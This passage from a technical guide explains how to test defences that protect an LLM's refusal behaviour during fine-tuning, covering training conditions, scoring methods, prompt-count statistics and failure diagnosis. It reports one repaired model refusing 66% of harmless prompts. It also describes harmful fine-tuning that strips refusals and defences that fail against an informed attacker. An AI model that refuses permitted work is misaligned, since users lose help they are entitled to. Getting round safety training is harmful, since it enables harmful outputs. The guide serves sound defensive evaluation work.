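Whether performance is equal also depends on how it is measured. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removing the strongest directions from contaminated adapters kept 98% of the improvement in loss on reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in word overlap between the model's own answers and the references. A comparison based on loss would have missed most of the drop in performance, so the trainer should measure the answers users will see.

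### Vary the conditions, then remove the protection

Tests should first vary the length of training. Removing the two strongest directions restored Llama's refusal rate to 85% after one pass of harmful fine-tuning, but to only 34% after eight. Longer harmless training has no consistent effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that unsafe answers usually increased in the first two passes and then declined, while Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rise or stay level. Measuring after every pass shows which pattern applies.

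Tests with contaminated data should vary the number of harmful examples and their share of the dataset separately, for example by putting 5, 25 and 100 harmful examples into datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

The choice of task matters because some harmless datasets do almost no damage to safety. When Kim, Kwak and colleagues trained the same Llama model without protection on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, attack success was 0.0%, so any scheme tested on that data would appear to work. Tests should also cover a range of learning rates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005, and Yang and colleagues report that two defences based on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of rates.

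Each condition also needs several random seeds. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 checkpoints, repeating every recipe with five seeds. After four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. If each method is run only once, the worse one could easily score better.

The final test is to fine-tune the protected model again on a different harmless task with the protection switched off, as a later team might. The tester also fine-tunes the original aligned model and the ordinary fine-tuned model on this second task, and records how many steps each of the three models takes to lose, say, half its refusals. If the protected model loses them much sooner than the original, the first round of fine-tuning left damage that its refusal rate didn't reveal.

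### Score the answers in more than one way

A refusal rate and a harmfulness rate can lead to different conclusions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts with both a search for refusal phrases and Llama Guard. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. Of these answers, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated them safe, as when a model gives a warning or changes the subject. The other 736 contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated them unsafe. Reporting only the refusal rate will overstate the danger of the first group, and counting every safe answer as a refusal will hide the fact that the model has stopped refusing.

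Two measures of safety can even move in opposite directions during training. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues often saw the share of unsafe responses fall while compliance with harmful requests rose. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, but less safe on prompts from BeaverTails.

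Incoherent answers can distort both kinds of score. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen3-4B model answered harmful prompts with single letters, and Llama Guard rated many of them unsafe even though a single letter gives no harmful help. The unsafe share for the most accurate checkpoint on that task was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is usually high for incoherent text. But an endlessly repeated phrase is very predictable, so a loop of "I'm sorry" would count as a fluent refusal unless the tester also checks for repetition.

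The test set should also include harmless requests. In one attempt to repair a damaged Qwen2.5-14B, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* added a refusal direction back into the model's activations. The model then refused 98% of harmful prompts, almost exactly as many as the original, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none. The test should cover both ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public set, has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

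The settings for generating answers should be the same for every method. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama models gave more harmful answers on average when they sampled words at random than when they always chose the most probable word. Sampling also makes a model's score vary between runs of the same test.

### Five checks for a defence based on location

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* ends with five checks for any defence that finds where refusal resides and then protects or repairs that place:

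1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. Neither layer freezing nor removal of the two strongest directions passed this check.
2. Report the range over which the defence works, including the point where it fails.
3. Test harmless prompts, which would have exposed the Qwen repair at once.
4. Beat a matched control, such as an update shrunk to the same size.
5. Give the defender a visible sign of failure. The team built a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads over its singular directions, and set its threshold on 75 harmless fine-tunes to allow 5% false alarms. It flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which removing the two strongest directions failed. Ten of the 11 that it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes.

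The first check matters less for a company that controls its own training and worries only about accidental contamination, but the other four still apply in full. None of the five checks measures whether task performance stays equal, so a defence could pass them all and still prevent the model from learning.

### How many prompts are enough

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ independent test prompts, the standard error of that share is

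$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a refusal rate of 0.94, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 50} \approx 0.034$ on 50 prompts and about 0.010 on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. The usual 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.87 to 1.01 on 50 prompts, but a refusal rate can't exceed 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this normal approximation usually gives error bars that are far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.84 to 0.98 on the same 50 prompts.

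To compare two schemes tested on separate samples of prompts, combine their errors:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The table compares a scheme with a refusal rate of 0.94 to four others. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Second scheme refuses | Difference on 50 prompts | Told apart? | Difference on 520 prompts | Told apart? |
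|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.4 standard errors | No | 1.3 standard errors | No |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | No | 2.4 | Yes |
| 0.86 | 1.3 | No | 4.3 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 2.1 | Barely | 6.9 | Yes |

With 50 prompts, the second scheme's score has to fall to about 0.81 before the difference is clear, while with 520 prompts a fall to about 0.91 is enough. Even a perfect score on 50 prompts doesn't show that a scheme prevents all harmful answers, because zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of nearly 6%.

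A small test is often more sensitive if both models get the same prompts and their responses are compared prompt by prompt. Suppose one model refuses 47 of 50 prompts and the other refuses 41, a gap of 1.9 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. If the first model refuses everything the second does plus six more, the chance that all six differences would favour the same model by luck is $2 \times 0.5^6$, or 3%. If the first model refuses eight prompts that the second doesn't, and the second refuses two that the first doesn't, the net gap is still six, but the chance of a split at least that uneven is 11%.

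Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the differences between training runs. With 440 prompts, each score in Fraser and colleagues' test has a standard error of about 0.02, so sampling alone would typically spread five scores over a range of about 0.05. The actual spread in their most extreme case was 0.09. Running three seeds on the same 50 prompts isn't equivalent to testing 150 different prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one seed tends to be hard for the others. A good test therefore uses several hundred prompts and several seeds, with the variation from each reported separately.

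### Tracing a failure to its cause

Several faults can produce the same bad score, so each test below changes one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights move | Momentum or weight decay, or an error in the mask | Take one step with a fresh optimiser and no decay. Any remaining movement points to the mask itself. |
| Updates enter the protected subspace | The optimiser rescales them after projection, or the projector is wrong | Repeat the step with plain gradient descent. If the leak disappears, the optimiser caused it. |
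| Nothing protected moves, but refusal falls | The directions are out of date, or other weights bypass them | Recompute the directions during training. If refusal still falls, extend the protection to every layer. |
| A random mask or subspace works as well | Any restriction of that size limits the damage | Compare both with a shrunk update and a lower learning rate at equal task accuracy. |
| The model doesn't learn the task | The protected subspace is too large, or it contains directions the task needs | Protect equally many random directions. If the model now learns, the original choice overlapped with the task. |
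| Refusal is high, but users complain | The model refuses harmless requests too | Compare its refusals on harmless prompts with those of the original aligned model. |
| Refusal is low, but few answers are unsafe | The model gives warnings without a stock refusal phrase, or it no longer writes coherently | Check perplexity and repetition, then read a sample of answers. |
| Many unsafe ratings after multiple-choice training | Real harm, or a judge confused by fragments | Score only the fluent answers, and have a person read the rest. |
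| Protection fails only in longer contaminated runs | More training steps, or more harmful examples | Hold the number of steps fixed and vary the harmful examples, then do the reverse. |
| The better scheme changes from run to run | Differences between seeds, or too few prompts | Rescore the same checkpoints on more prompts. If the order still changes between seeds, add training runs. |
| Refusal collapses in a second, unprotected fine-tune | Hidden damage from the first round, or a second task that is harmful to any model | Run the second task on the original aligned model and compare how quickly refusal falls. |
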